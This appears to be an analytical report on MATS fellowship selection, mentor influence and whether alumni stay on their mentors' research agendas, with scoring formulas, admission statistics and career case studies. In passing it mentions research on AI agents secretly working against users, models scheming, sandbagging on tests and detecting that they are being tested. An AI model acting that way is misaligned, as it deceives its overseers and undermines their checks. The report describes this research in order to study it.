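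In a small field, the people who know an agenda well enough to judge it are often the ones who mentor on it. MATS required advisers to declare conflicts of interest and ignored any ratings they gave themselves. But prospective mentors had asked for nearly three times as many fellows as there were places, so an adviser who also mentored could gain by giving a rival a low rating. There is no evidence that anyone did. Because the names are public, readers can see that this incentive existed, which they couldn't have learned from the statistics. Habryka has since been listed as a mentor for winter 2027.

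### What is left for the fellow to choose

Once a fellow has a place, the mentor's needs determine how much of the agenda the fellow can still shape. Some mentors want an engineer to run experiments they have already planned, and the engineer mainly decides how to do the work. Others want a research assistant who will help develop the agenda and can influence which question comes next. Others want a future research lead who can choose a new question within the mentor's area. In all three cases, the mentor has already settled on an account of the alignment problem.

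A fellow can move between these roles. In one empirical stream, everyone works on the same project, building monitors that detect when an AI agent is secretly working against its users. The mentor has already planned the likely next step, a contest between AI systems, some trained to attack and others to defend. But fellows make most day-to-day decisions, and the mentor hopes that after a few weeks they will understand the project better than the mentor does and have their own view of where it should go.

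Fellows have more freedom in some of the newer tracks. A biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 cohort offers "wide latitude" to choose a project, including ideas the mentor has never considered. In MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* track, the mentors of a stream on how AI could leave people economically powerless suggest three projects, and applicants must turn one into a sharper question or propose their own. Fellows in both streams need a mentor's approval, and mentors in the second may redirect fellows whose work falls outside the stream's area.

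The winter 2023-24 mentors most often shaped a fellow's project without assigning it outright. They had good reason to keep the project close to their own work. In a survey, 95% said another fellow would have reduced the time they had for their own projects, and a fellow who works on the mentor's questions makes up for some of the lost time.

Fellows wanted different amounts of direction. One found that their mentor only wanted code and had no interest in discussing the wider aims of the research. Another was grateful for their mentor's advice on which directions to take, and thought they would have done far less valuable work alone. A third, whose mentor was hardly involved, enjoyed the intellectual freedom but would have liked more help.

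Applicants can't always tell which role they are applying for. A fellow in the summer 2023 cohort saw some people lose momentum early because they were waiting for instructions from mentors who expected them to find their own direction. Others were given a ready-made project and wished they had more say. The fellow had the rough impression that less experienced mentors tended to want collaborators to help develop their ideas, while senior mentors with established agendas wanted people who could either run the experiments or work out for themselves what to do.

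## Mentors and newcomers choosing each other for shared views

Mentors may look for several qualities in a fellow, and applicants have their own preferences. Some of the qualities that bring them together have little to do with which agenda the fellow later pursues, while others nearly guarantee the choice.

### Skill, concern, experience and assumptions

A mentor may look for applicants with the skills a project needs, such as writing code or proving theorems. The mentor may also want people who are worried about AI and hope to prevent a disaster, or who have already worked on the mentor's subject. Finally, the mentor and applicant may share assumptions about alignment, such as what makes it hard and what kind of research could help.

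Choosing fellows for their skill and concern about AI doesn't determine which agenda they pursue, since a good programmer who fears an AI takeover could join a control stream as easily as an interpretability stream. But when mentors choose fellows for topic experience or shared assumptions, they directly reproduce their agenda by taking on people who already do the work or believe in it. If those fellows are still on the agenda years later, selection may explain it better than the mentor's influence.

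A hypothetical physicist applies to an interpretability stream. She has published on turbulence, programs well, is strong in mathematics and thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone. But she has never run an experiment on a language model, and she doubts that anyone will understand neural networks well enough, soon enough, to make a powerful one safe. She meets the criteria for skill and concern but not those for topic experience and assumptions. If a mentor takes her anyway and she is doing interpretability two years later, the mentor probably influenced that choice. The same outcome would be much weaker evidence of a mentor's influence if the applicant had met all four criteria.

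MATS as a whole doesn't ask applicants to agree with any agenda. Kidd, who co-directs it, once described the ideal applicant as someone with an introductory course's worth of knowledge of the field, some research experience and a strong wish to reduce catastrophic risks. Individual mentors are more particular:

- Demski requires mathematical proofs and some probability theory, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*. Demski also prefers applicants who know updateless decision theory, an account of how an agent should choose its policies, and logical induction, a way to give probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Both come from agent foundations, so an applicant who knows them has probably spent time with that agenda.
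- Richard Ngo's work on how groups of agents form coalitions mainly suits people who have read Ngo's writings on the subject "and find them interesting", according to MATS's *Richard Ngo*.
- Arthur Conmy, an interpretability mentor, writes in MATS's *Summer 2026* that it helps if applicants are motivated to make interpretability useful. The physicist would struggle to say that she is.
- Team Shard takes its name from shard theory, but MATS's *Team Shard* lists only skills and experience, such as machine-learning engineering and the ability to write a paper.

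These criteria mostly concern applicants' knowledge and interests. People can know a theory well and think it is wrong, but few newcomers spend months learning a theory they expect to reject.

### From mentors' questions to a central score

In the summer 2022 programme, SERI's organisers asked each mentor for questions that would be enough to identify people the mentor would be happy to supervise. Newcomers could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions. Those who got through spent about ten hours a week for four weeks reading about a research agenda, then two weeks on a trial project with a mentor. They started the eight-week main phase only if the trial went well.

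A mentor's own questions can test for any of the four kinds of match. They also favor people who have read the mentor's work, even if the mentor doesn't want to test for agreement. The process was much the same three years later. *Apply to MATS 8.0* (2025) told applicants that each mentor would review them independently, mainly on their answers to the mentor's questions and their relevant research experience. It also advised them that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones, which gave them a reason to focus on a mentor whose work they already knew.

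MATS centralised the first stages for summer 2026. A language model screened out those of the roughly 2,200 applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, and then graded the rest against written criteria. On the empirical track, the grades went into a single score:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS weighted applicants' research experience by its relevance to the streams they applied to, using a multiplier of 1.0 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

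Suppose the physicist gets 90 out of 100 for research skills, 85 for technical execution and 70 for soft skills. With directly relevant experience, her overall score would be about 85. Her work on turbulence is distant from interpretability, so she scores about 67. An interpretability researcher with the same technical and soft skills but only 60 for research skills would score 70 and rank above her.

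The discount depends on an applicant's experience with the topic, not their assumptions about it. A researcher who had spent five years on interpretability and decided that it was hopeless would still get the full 1.0. The discount also doesn't shut out newcomers from other fields, since an applicant with perfect marks and distant experience would score 80. MATS found that the score worked best as a minimum threshold. Streams almost never chose applicants from the bottom deciles of those who reached the final stage, so the discount matters most to applicants it pushes into that group.

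Across all tracks, 1,059 applicants reached the final stage, in which each stream drew up a ranked list of the people it wanted.

### Agreement about the risks

The 2026 application form also asked people to rank AI risks by importance. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference ordering. In an unsigned May 2026 analysis of summer 2026 admissions, MATS tested whether this score predicted success. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that among applicants in the top fifth of scores, 15.1% received a ranking from at least one stream, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. The rates for the three fifths in between rose with score, from 5.3% to 8.4% to 10.5%.

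Much of this gap arose before any stream made a choice, because people with low scores were less likely to reach the final stage. MATS attributes most of the gap to the earlier stages, but its figures only weakly support this. A randomly chosen applicant whom some stream ranked had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the 791 empirical-track applicants in the final stage, the figure was still 61%. The two groups are not quite comparable, since the first covers every track, but mentors seem to have had some preference for people who agreed with the reference ordering, or for some trait that goes with agreeing.

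It is hard to say what the score measures. It may reflect concern about AI, since people who have thought hard about catastrophe probably rank AI near the top, but it may also reflect knowledge of what MATS wants to hear or real agreement about which dangers matter. The physicist would probably score well, even though she rejects the assumptions of the stream she wants to join. Because MATS used one ordering for everybody, the score cannot match fellows to the views of particular mentors, but it can make a whole cohort more alike in how its members rank the risks.

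The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants had taken part in hardly predicted whether a stream would rank them, and their years of involvement predicted it only weakly. References were more informative, especially those from people at AI safety organisations. Having one person in the field vouch for them apparently helps newcomers more than having taken many courses.

### What the streams chose

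Mentors made most of the difficult choices themselves. At the first stage, the language model also advised on whether each applicant suited each stream. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 applications to 46 streams. The model recommended advancing 91% of them, and mentors ranked 3% of the applications it recommended.

Many newcomers seem to arrive without a firm attachment to one agenda. In the same figures, final-stage applicants applied to an average of between eight and nine streams each. Some were surely hedging, but if an applicant would accept any of eight mentors, much of their first agenda depends on which mentor accepts them.

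The agent foundations mentors had far fewer people to choose from than most. Sharkey's interpretability stream received about 400 of these applications and ranked five people, while Demski's received 60, Ngo's received 80, and each ranked 13. MATS describes its theory track, which includes Demski's stream, as a bet that experiments on current models will not settle some of the hardest questions in alignment. Most people who apply to Demski presumably think that bet is reasonable. Demski's fellows may therefore share Demski's assumptions even if Demski never selects for them, because people who don't share them apply elsewhere.

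Mentors also differed in which skills they valued. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how strongly each skill was associated with a place on a stream's list. The table converts those estimates into odds ratios. A figure of 2 means that an applicant who scored one standard deviation higher on a skill than another applicant, with the same scores on the others, had twice the odds of a place on at least one list in that group of streams.

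| Streams | Relevant research | ML engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Control and oversight | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Interpretability mentors favoured mathematics and relevant research, while control and oversight mentors favoured software engineering and soft skills. The accompanying commentary describes control and oversight streams as strongly averse to mathematics, but their estimate for mathematics is slightly positive. Each row is based on at most about 60 successful applicants, so the small differences mean little.

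Mathematics made up only 7% of the central score, but it was the most important factor for interpretability streams, so the physicist would do better with the mentors than in the central scoring, if she got that far. Her lack of relevant research would hurt her at both stages. It would have hurt her much less in an evaluations stream, where relevant research hardly mattered.

Mentors on the same track varied widely in how far their preferences agreed with the central score. In MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, Roger Grosse's ranking of eight applicants closely matched their central scores, with a correlation of 0.88. For Conmy's eight applicants the correlation was −0.60, so Conmy tended to prefer those with lower scores. With so few applicants in each stream, chance could explain much of this difference. But yams, a commenter writing as a member of MATS staff,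 had noticed something similar in an earlier cohort, where mentors used very different criteria and seldom competed for the same top candidates.

The newcomers' preferences counted too. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that, of the 108 people who accepted offers, 37% went to their first-choice stream and 61% to one of their top three. Another 22% went to a stream lower on their list, and 17% went to one they had not listed, mostly because they had not submitted a list. Among the 90 who had listed their stream, 44% got their first choice and 73% got one of their top three.

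These figures probably understate how many people got the subject they wanted, because someone who missed a first-choice control stream could end up in one of the twelve other control streams. Even so, 50 fellows in one cohort went to a stream they had listed below another, and their later careers could help separate mentors' influence from selection.

### Whether mentors should want engineers

In the comments on Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd and Habryka argued about what mentors were selecting for. Kidd had written that MATS's standards had risen with every cohort. Habryka thought it was obvious that the typical fellow had been getting worse. He wrote that by the end of a programme, half of the fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk.

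Kidd pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and only 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and coding-test scores had gone up. Habryka answered that he would expect a falling acceptance rate if the programme had become prestigious enough for people to shape their applications to its tests. Kidd then agreed with part of the criticism, writing that more and more mentors care mainly about how well someone can carry out research, usually in machine learning, and not about their grasp of AI safety strategy. Kidd considered this "a feature, not a bug".

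The 2026 analysis weakens Kidd's evidence but doesn't prove Habryka right. MATS found that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Coding-test scores predicted who got in, but in three cohorts they had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the same people. Habryka's figure of one half was an impression. Someone who was a fellow in both 2023 and 2025 thought it was partly true. They had met 2025 fellows who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but believed most were very concerned about it.

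If Kidd is right that most mentors choose fellows for their skill, those fellows should be freer to change agendas later. But a mentor who wants an engineer for an existing project has little reason to care what the engineer thinks of it. Fellows chosen this way may stay on an agenda because nobody asked them to judge it.

Ngo, who commented on the same exchange, differed from both of them, caring less about whether technical researchers feared existential risk than about whether they wanted to understand very deeply how intelligence works. Ngo thought most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session looked shallow, and had since chosen fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without feeling much pressure to produce anything. Ngo was unsure how this would turn out. Choosing fellows this way selects for a style of research, and people who like that style are more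 likely to end up in agent foundations than in evaluations.

### The case for like-minded fellows

Mentors have little time, and working with a newcomer who shares their views saves some of it, because the two do not have to spend their weekly meetings arguing about whether interpretability can work. Kidd has described research training as an apprenticeship in which people pass on knowledge that is hard to put into words. A newcomer who questions every step will probably absorb less of that knowledge.

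*Field-Building and Deep Models*, a dialogue from around 2018 between two invented characters, takes the argument further. One character, ben, compares a research group to a start-up. Start-up founders make thousands of decisions based on a detailed picture of their product that outsiders find strange, so co-founders need to share at least 90% of that picture. The same applies to research groups with unusual ideas about AI, ben says, and even their web designers need to understand what the group is for.

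The comparison is reasonable for people who set a group's direction, but most fellows don't set one. An engineer who builds a monitor for a control project has to know what it should detect, but can build it well while doubting that control is the best approach. The physicist would need to understand her mentor's reasons to choose a sensible next experiment, but she wouldn't need to accept them.

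Choosing people you already know also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recruited a team called Dovetail, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it is much easier to take on someone you know than to vet "a random person from the internet". This reasoning favors acquaintances whether or not they share your views, but in a small field where people live and work close together, they often do.

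Another reason to choose newcomers for shared views is concern about their motives. Habryka was pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about existential risk, even if they could learn research judgement on the job. MATS can't control what fellows do after they leave, and many of the skills it teaches are also useful for making AI more powerful. Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* had helped to recruit people at workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups, between 2018 and 2020. The participant whose plans changed most clearly because of the recruiting conversations left a job outside machine learning a few months later to work on making OpenAI's systems more capable.

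One case is little evidence of how often this happens. It does show that interest in AI safety doesn't determine what someone will do about it, so mentors have good reason to look for concern. But the physicist already has that concern, so her motives are no reason to reject her for doubting interpretability.

### The case for fellows who disagree

People who share a mentor's assumptions find it harder to notice when those assumptions are wrong. Transformer quotes researchers who compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its makers, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They observed that a small, tight-knit group had written most of the papers on scheming, and that people who already expect AI to go rogue may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. A fellow who shares the mentor's expectations is less likely to suggest a more ordinary explanation.

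However, researchers who work on an agenda also find serious faults in it. Lee Sharkey used to work on sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's activity into parts that people can interpret. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, Sharkey now thinks this family of methods has several problems, and developed a different approach with colleagues. Sharkey could see the problems after years of working with the methods, while a newcomer with a general distrust of interpretability might have missed them.

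Disagreement seems to be most useful in people who know the agenda well. In the 2018 dialogue, ben reports that MIRI researchers wanted people who understood many of their models, still disagreed, and would work on ideas from a new perspective. They wanted such people even more than they wanted more people to work on agent foundations, MIRI's own agenda. This report is second-hand, and ben is a character who doesn't represent any single person, but other mentors have expressed similar wishes. In another version of Ngo's stream description, MATS says Ngo thinks the best candidates probably have "something interesting to say" about Ngo's existing work, which could include saying that it is mistaken.

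Fellows must also feel able to disagree aloud, because admitting people who disagree achieves little if they soon learn to stop. The physicist will need her mentor's endorsement to get an extension, and probably a reference later, so she has reasons to keep her doubts to herself or talk herself out of them. Sharkey believes people do better research when they want to do it, and so doesn't tell fellows which direction to take. This addresses part of the problem, though Sharkey still prefers projects that at least draw on the new approach.

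A mentor with several strong candidates may give up little by choosing one who disagrees with them, because the mentor can't tell with much confidence from the applications who will do best. According to MATS, all the information in the applications combined explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three past cohorts. Sharkey, with about 400 applications, can choose a candidate who disagrees more easily than Demski, who has 60.

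Nobody can yet check whether fellows who share their mentor's views do better work. Mentors' ratings are the obvious evidence, but MATS found that the ratings of separate qualities were all correlated, as if each mentor had formed one overall impression of the fellow. A fellow who agreed with the mentor might get higher marks for research because the two got on well.

One reader of the 2018 dialogue suggested that people within an organisation should think alike, so that they explore an idea deeply enough, but that organisations should differ from each other, so that the field explores widely. If streams worked like this, the physicist could leave interpretability to people who believe in it and work with a control mentor who shares her doubts. But this only works for doubts that some other mentor shares.

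## Whether alumni stay on their mentor's agenda

Programmes often report that most of their alumni still work in AI safety. An alumnus can do so for years while keeping little else from the fellowship. There are five things a former fellow might keep:

- the field, by still working on AI safety in some form
- the topic, such as deception or the insides of neural networks
- the method, meaning the same tools and kinds of experiment, whatever the question
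- the mentor's assumptions about what makes alignment hard and what would help
- the mentor as a collaborator, by writing papers together or joining the same team

A former fellow counts as staying on a mentor's agenda only if they keep its topic, its method and most of its assumptions. Retention is the share of a mentor's former fellows who still work on that agenda after a stated time.

Joseph Bloom kept his mentor's method but took up a different agenda. According to MATS, Bloom worked under Nanda in the winter 2023-24 cohort and wrote SAE Lens, a software package for sparse autoencoders. At the time, Nanda still hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, a hope he later lost. Bloom now heads model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and works on how people could lose control of AI systems and whether they can monitor them. His team has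 published a study of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. He still works on interpretability, but he now connects it to a question about how models behave, which matters even if nobody ever fully explains how they work. A survey of only his field or methods would count him as having stayed on Nanda's agenda.

### What the alumni data count

Four datasets follow fellows after they leave. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts in 2024, and MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025. MATS also contacted fellows about five months after its spring 2024 extension. The fourth dataset is Clay's collection of profiles, from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*

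| Dataset | People | Response rate | What it records | One result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 | 46% | Work, publications, connections | 78% do alignment research |
| MATS survey, 2025 | 123, of whom MATS analysed 106 | Not published | Employers, publications, funding, how MATS helped | 21 credit a mentor's reference |
| MATS extension follow-up, 2024 | 18 of 36 | 50% | Jobs and career plans | 61% work full-time on AI safety |
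| Clay's profiles | 647 | Not a survey | Other fellowships, whether still in the field | About 80% work in AI safety |

None of these datasets measures whether alumni stay on their mentor's agenda. At most, they give an imprecise measure of whether people stay in the field.

The 78% in the 2024 survey includes 49% who had a job or internship in alignment and 29% who were doing independent research. More than half of the alumni didn't respond, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if all of them had left alignment, to 90%, if all of them had stayed.

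In the same survey, 54% of respondents said they had made a connection with a mentor or adviser through MATS. This figure doesn't show how many still worked with the mentor who had supervised them, because the question also covered people whom fellows met at networking events, and an alumnus who had since lost touch with an adviser could still say yes. One respondent described a "continuous productive research dialogue" with their mentor that had lasted almost two years. MATS noticed that many of those who planned to continue in research were interested in mechanistic interpretability, but did not report who their mentors had been.

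The 2025 survey relied on volunteers, and MATS warns that they were unusually engaged and successful. But the survey also counted missing answers about publications and funding as "no", which biases some results downward.

Clay found people through LinkedIn, so his dataset leaves out anyone who didn't mention their fellowship there. He used AI tools to extract the information and judged by eye who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. His figure is close to the 75% that MATS reports for its pre-2026 alumni.

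Clay's data on repeat fellowships could be a starting point for studying agendas. A second fellowship usually means a second mentor, so someone could check how many of the 72 people who did another fellowship chose an agenda like their first. The 72 include 20% of ERA's alumni and 7% of MATS's. Clay suggests using the dataset to measure how many alumni are still in the field after one, two and three years, but that would not show what they work on.

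Neel Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* that he had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years, and that seven of them were doing interpretability at leading AI companies. At least 14% had stayed in interpretability, and the true figure is probably much higher because his count leaves out those working on it at universities, non-profits and government institutes.

### Reasons to stay

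Fellows most need their mentor's support when the main programme ends. Fifty applied for the spring 2024 extension and MATS accepted 36. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a good review of their research plan, and outside funding. An older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that MATS's executives, and probably the funders, would ask for the mentor's opinion and usually defer to it. MATS does not report how many of the 14 unsuccessful applicants lacked an endorsement. A mentor can endorse work on someone else's agenda, but a fellow who changes direction halfway through the programme has less to show by the end.

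Most fellows also have unfinished work, so a fellow who is still on the mentor's agenda a year later may just be finishing a paper. Almost all the extension fellows had applied because they were excited about their research and felt that ten weeks had been only enough to get it started. By the end of the extension, about 75% had published a paper, a blog post or some code.

The extension can also loosen a fellow's tie to their mentor. The two usually meet less often then, and Sara Price, a fellow, valued the time to explore independently and work with people from other streams.

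Fellows who change agendas also have to earn the trust of new people, because a mentor's reference may not cover the skills the new work requires. In the 2025 survey, 21 alumni credited a reference from a mentor, who could vouch for their research. A control researcher can describe how well a former fellow ran control experiments, but may have little to say about whether the same person can prove theorems.

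Shared code makes the next project on an agenda take less work. Interpretability fellows in the extension study mentioned TransformerLens, a software library for examining language models, and the training that Nanda gives at the start. Fellows who tested models for dangerous abilities used Inspect, a package that the UK AI Security Institute had made popular. Several mentors in MATS's megastream share their infrastructure, and MATS reports that their fellows frequently get funding and further mentorship to complete their projects.

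These benefits depend on people knowing about each other's work. Some later MATS fellows set out to extend a former fellow's research without knowing that person, and MATS thought an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

### Reasons to leave

Fellows cannot always find a job on the agenda they know. Of the 16 people who answered a survey near the end of the spring 2024 extension, almost all hoped to join an existing organisation. Five months later, MATS found that outcomes rarely matched plans exactly. A third of the 18 people in the follow-up were doing independent research, 22% were working on a PhD and 17% had no job. People who need an income may have to work on whichever agenda has openings, and AI companies offer many of the jobs.

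At least 60% of the fellows who answered the end-of-extension survey were unsure about their career direction, even after spending a whole programme and an extension on one agenda. Their doubts included which research agendas were most promising.

Disappointing results can also persuade people, including the mentor, to leave an agenda. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why the Google DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. One reason was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that people were testing it. The researchers had more success with activation steering, a simple technique that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, than with more complex methods. Nanda's team now prefers problems where it can measure whether a technique helps with a particular safety goal.

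Mentors change their own agendas, so any figure for retention has to specify whether it refers to the agenda the fellow joined or the one the mentor has now. Nanda's views began to change in mid-2024, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. A fellow who had joined Nanda to reverse-engineer models, and was still doing so in 2026, would no longer be on Nanda's agenda, even though the fellow's own work had stayed the same. Alex Turner, who co-leads Team Shard, has moved even further. Turner once proved theorems about why AI systems might seek power and helped to develop shard theory, and now works on training models to keep certain behaviours constant, according to MATS.

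Bloom left the agenda Nanda had in early 2024, but his work on monitoring has a lot in common with Nanda's current agenda. He may have followed Nanda, or both may have responded to the same results.

New models also change which questions researchers can study. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer became common only after OpenAI released o1 in late 2024. Nanda's approach now includes reading that reasoning and altering it to see how the answer changes, which is often simpler than studying the network's internal activity. A fellow who had learned only older techniques would have had good reason to move on from them, whatever their mentor thought.

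### Five careers

The successful alumni featured on the MATS website took different paths after the programme, sometimes after working with the same mentor. MATS features them to attract applicants, so their careers aren't evidence of how common each path is.

Arthur Conmy, a former fellow in Nanda's stream, stayed on Nanda's agenda. Conmy now leads applied interpretability at Google DeepMind, working for Nanda on the same topic with the same methods. But Nanda mentions that Conmy already had several very good interpretability papers before the fellowship, so Conmy's career is better evidence of selection than of influence. Conmy also interviews participants in Nanda's trial research sprint whom Nanda has no room for, as candidates for a separate MATS stream.

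Johannes Treutlein left the agenda he first worked on with his mentor, but moved to his mentor's new one. In summer 2022 he worked under Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which they wrote together, is about how people might safely use AI systems that make predictions. Treutlein published a follow-up paper on getting such systems to predict honestly, and began a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Since 2024 he has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, looking for flaws in the company's safety measures. Hubinger had also moved to Anthropic and led a team doing this work. Treutlein credits MATS with introducing him to Hubinger, whose projects would otherwise have been harder to join.

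Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland both worked in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI in the winter 2022-23 cohort, and each then helped start an organisation. Hobbhahn published work on interpretability, including a study of double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows. Hobbhahn then co-founded Apollo Research, which was closer to the stream's subject than the double descent study had been. In 2023, Apollo Research called detecting deception the largest and most tractable step towards preventing several kinds of AI catastrophe.

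Apollo Research kept Hubinger's topic but changed its methods over time. Its founding agenda had two parts, interpretability and tests of how models behave. Apollo thought interpretability was not yet good enough for the most advanced models, and hoped to combine the two approaches later. Its testers planned to start by giving models a lot of help to deceive, then gradually withdraw it to see whether the deception continued. They also planned to study which kinds of training made deception more likely. In 2024 Apollo tested o1 before its release and published evidence that leading models could scheme.

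*About Apollo* lists Apollo Research's work in 2026 as developing a science of scheming, advising governments and building a tool to monitor AI agents. In a four-month pilot, six Apollo staff work inside OpenAI and test models during training and internal use. Interpretability is no longer on the list. Apollo still works on the problem it started with, but mainly by testing and monitoring behaviour.

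Fellows may have come to share this agenda partly by talking to each other, not only through Hubinger's influence. Hobbhahn says founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let many of them see each other's research before committing to anything.

Hoogland kept Hubinger's support after leaving his agenda. During the fellowship, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop as they train, and he went on to lead a new organisation, Timaeus. It studies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that can describe how neural networks learn, and looks for sudden changes in a network's structure during training. In its launch announcement, Timaeus credits this agenda to Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. The announcement describes only one of the three core team members, Hoogland, as a MATS fellow.

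Hubinger advised Timaeus and was one of the four main contributors to its first grant, worth $142,000. He funded work outside his own agenda, which suggests he didn't expect former fellows to stay on it. Hoogland's group has stayed on Murfet's agenda instead. When Timaeus advertised for a research engineer in 2025, it still wanted someone to apply singular learning theory to alignment.

Thomas Larsen continued his mentor's work for a while, then left technical research. He worked under John Wentworth, an agent foundations researcher, in summer 2022, and under Nate Soares of MIRI the following winter. He continued his fellowship project at MIRI, but left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and is now at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Although he has clearly left the topic and methods behind, he may still share MIRI's view that alignment is extremely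 difficult. That view could be a reason to go into policy, but his job history isn't enough to confirm that he holds it.

Larsen also describes what he would have done without MATS. He was studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how to reason under deep uncertainty, because he liked the maths and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He says MATS gave him a much deeper understanding of the problem. If he is right, his mentors influenced him greatly even though he didn't stay on their agendas, so low retention doesn't show that mentors have little effect.

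### Measuring retention from public work

Researchers who study universities already have measures of what students keep from their supervisors. Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, studied 239,931 pairs of mentors and mentees in the biosciences. They measured how far each mentee stayed with the topics of their training:

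topic continuity = training topics that reappear later ÷ all training topics

If a fellow publishes on four topics during a fellowship and later returns to three of them, topic continuity is 0.75, whether those three topics make up all of the fellow's later work or only three papers out of thirty. Topic continuity also tends to rise with a longer follow-up period, because fellows have more time to return to an old topic.

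In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead measured the share of a mentee's topics on which the mentor had never published. They studied more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, and grouped papers into topics based on which ones other authors cited together. They also separated a mentor's main topics from minor ones, and checked their results by comparing the texts of the papers.

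This measure can also overstate a mentor's influence, because the mentor may have taken up a shared topic after the mentee did. Both studies require longer publication records than most alignment fellows have. Xing and colleagues included only scientists with at least 20 articles.

A study of alignment fellows could adapt these methods as follows:

1. Record each mentor's agenda at the start of the cohort, using the stream description and the mentor's papers from the previous two years. Record the mentor's current agenda separately.
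2. Collect the fellow's later papers and substantial blog posts, leaving out anything that reports the fellowship project.
3. Ask two people who don't know who the mentor was to assign each piece of work to an agenda, and report how often they agree.
4. Code the topic, method and stated assumptions separately, and note whether the mentor is a co-author.
5. Count a fellow as retained if most of their later work belongs to the mentor's original agenda. Report separately those who have published nothing.

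The third step could use Arb Research's list of about 70 agendas, though similar agendas would need merging if the two coders often confused them. Assumptions would be the hardest to code because authors often leave them out of technical papers, so sending authors a short questionnaire would help.

The second step matters because researchers in this field often publish in blog posts. In MATS's 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong. A study limited to journals and conferences would miss many of these alumni, and even one that covered all public work would miss those who publish nothing. MATS lists the papers its fellows have produced and marks which authors were fellows, which makes the search easier.

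It can be hard to identify a researcher's mentor. MATS lists Nina Panickssery as a fellow of Hubinger's in summer 2023 and attributes her paper on steering the Llama 2 language model to the fellowship. *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud* lists the same paper among Team Shard's results. If Panickssery had two mentors with different agendas, a study that recorded only one could count her as having left her mentor's agenda when she had stayed on the other mentor's. Studies should therefore list every mentor and report retention for each.

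The study also needs to exclude the period when fellowship papers are still coming out. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues treated the first three years after graduation as part of training. Alignment researchers publish faster, but an extension can last a year. Counting work published between 19 and 36 months after the main programme would allow for a full extension and six months of publication delay. For a cohort that finished in August 2024, that means March 2026 to August 2027.

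Collaboration needs its own rule because former fellows may stop writing with a mentor but continue to work with the mentor's colleagues. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) measures whether PhD graduates keep their adviser's collaborators within five years without the adviser's direct involvement. Graduates of late-career advisers were generally more likely to do so than graduates of early-career advisers, but the pattern was reversed in medicine and health. A comparison of alignment mentors should therefore account for their seniority.

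Finally, retention means little without a base rate, which is the share of similar people who work on the agenda anyway. Interpretability was so popular in the winter 2023-24 cohort that Rocket and colleagues planned to reduce its share. Many former fellows would therefore be working on it regardless of who supervised them. The best base rate would come from fellows in the same cohort who had other mentors, measured over the same months.

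Suppose 60% of fellows with interpretability mentors still work on interpretability, compared with 40% of other fellows who work on it, and that the figures for agent foundations are 25% and 2%. Retention is much higher for interpretability, but the gap is slightly larger for agent foundations, at 23 points compared with 20. Estimating the mentors' influence would still require something like a near-miss comparison, because neither gap measures it.

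## Research lineages from the founding alignment groups

Some former fellows become mentors and can pass an agenda on to people who have never met the person who started it. Nina Panickssery, a former fellow of Evan Hubinger's, joined Anthropic and has since mentored several cohorts at SPAR and MATS, according to MATS. Her fellows may be learning something that Hubinger learned from his own mentors and then taught her.

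### What counts as a lineage

A lineage consists of two or more generations of researchers, each of which mentored the next and passed on an identifiable assumption or method. That assumption or method should appear in the mentor's work from before the pair met and in the mentee's work after the supervision ended. A general worry about AI wouldn't count, because nearly everyone in the field has it, but the use of a particular software library would, as would the belief that models will learn to behave well only while people are testing them.

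A lineage needs at least one mentor and one former mentee. A third generation is much better evidence of one, because its members may never have had to please the founder.

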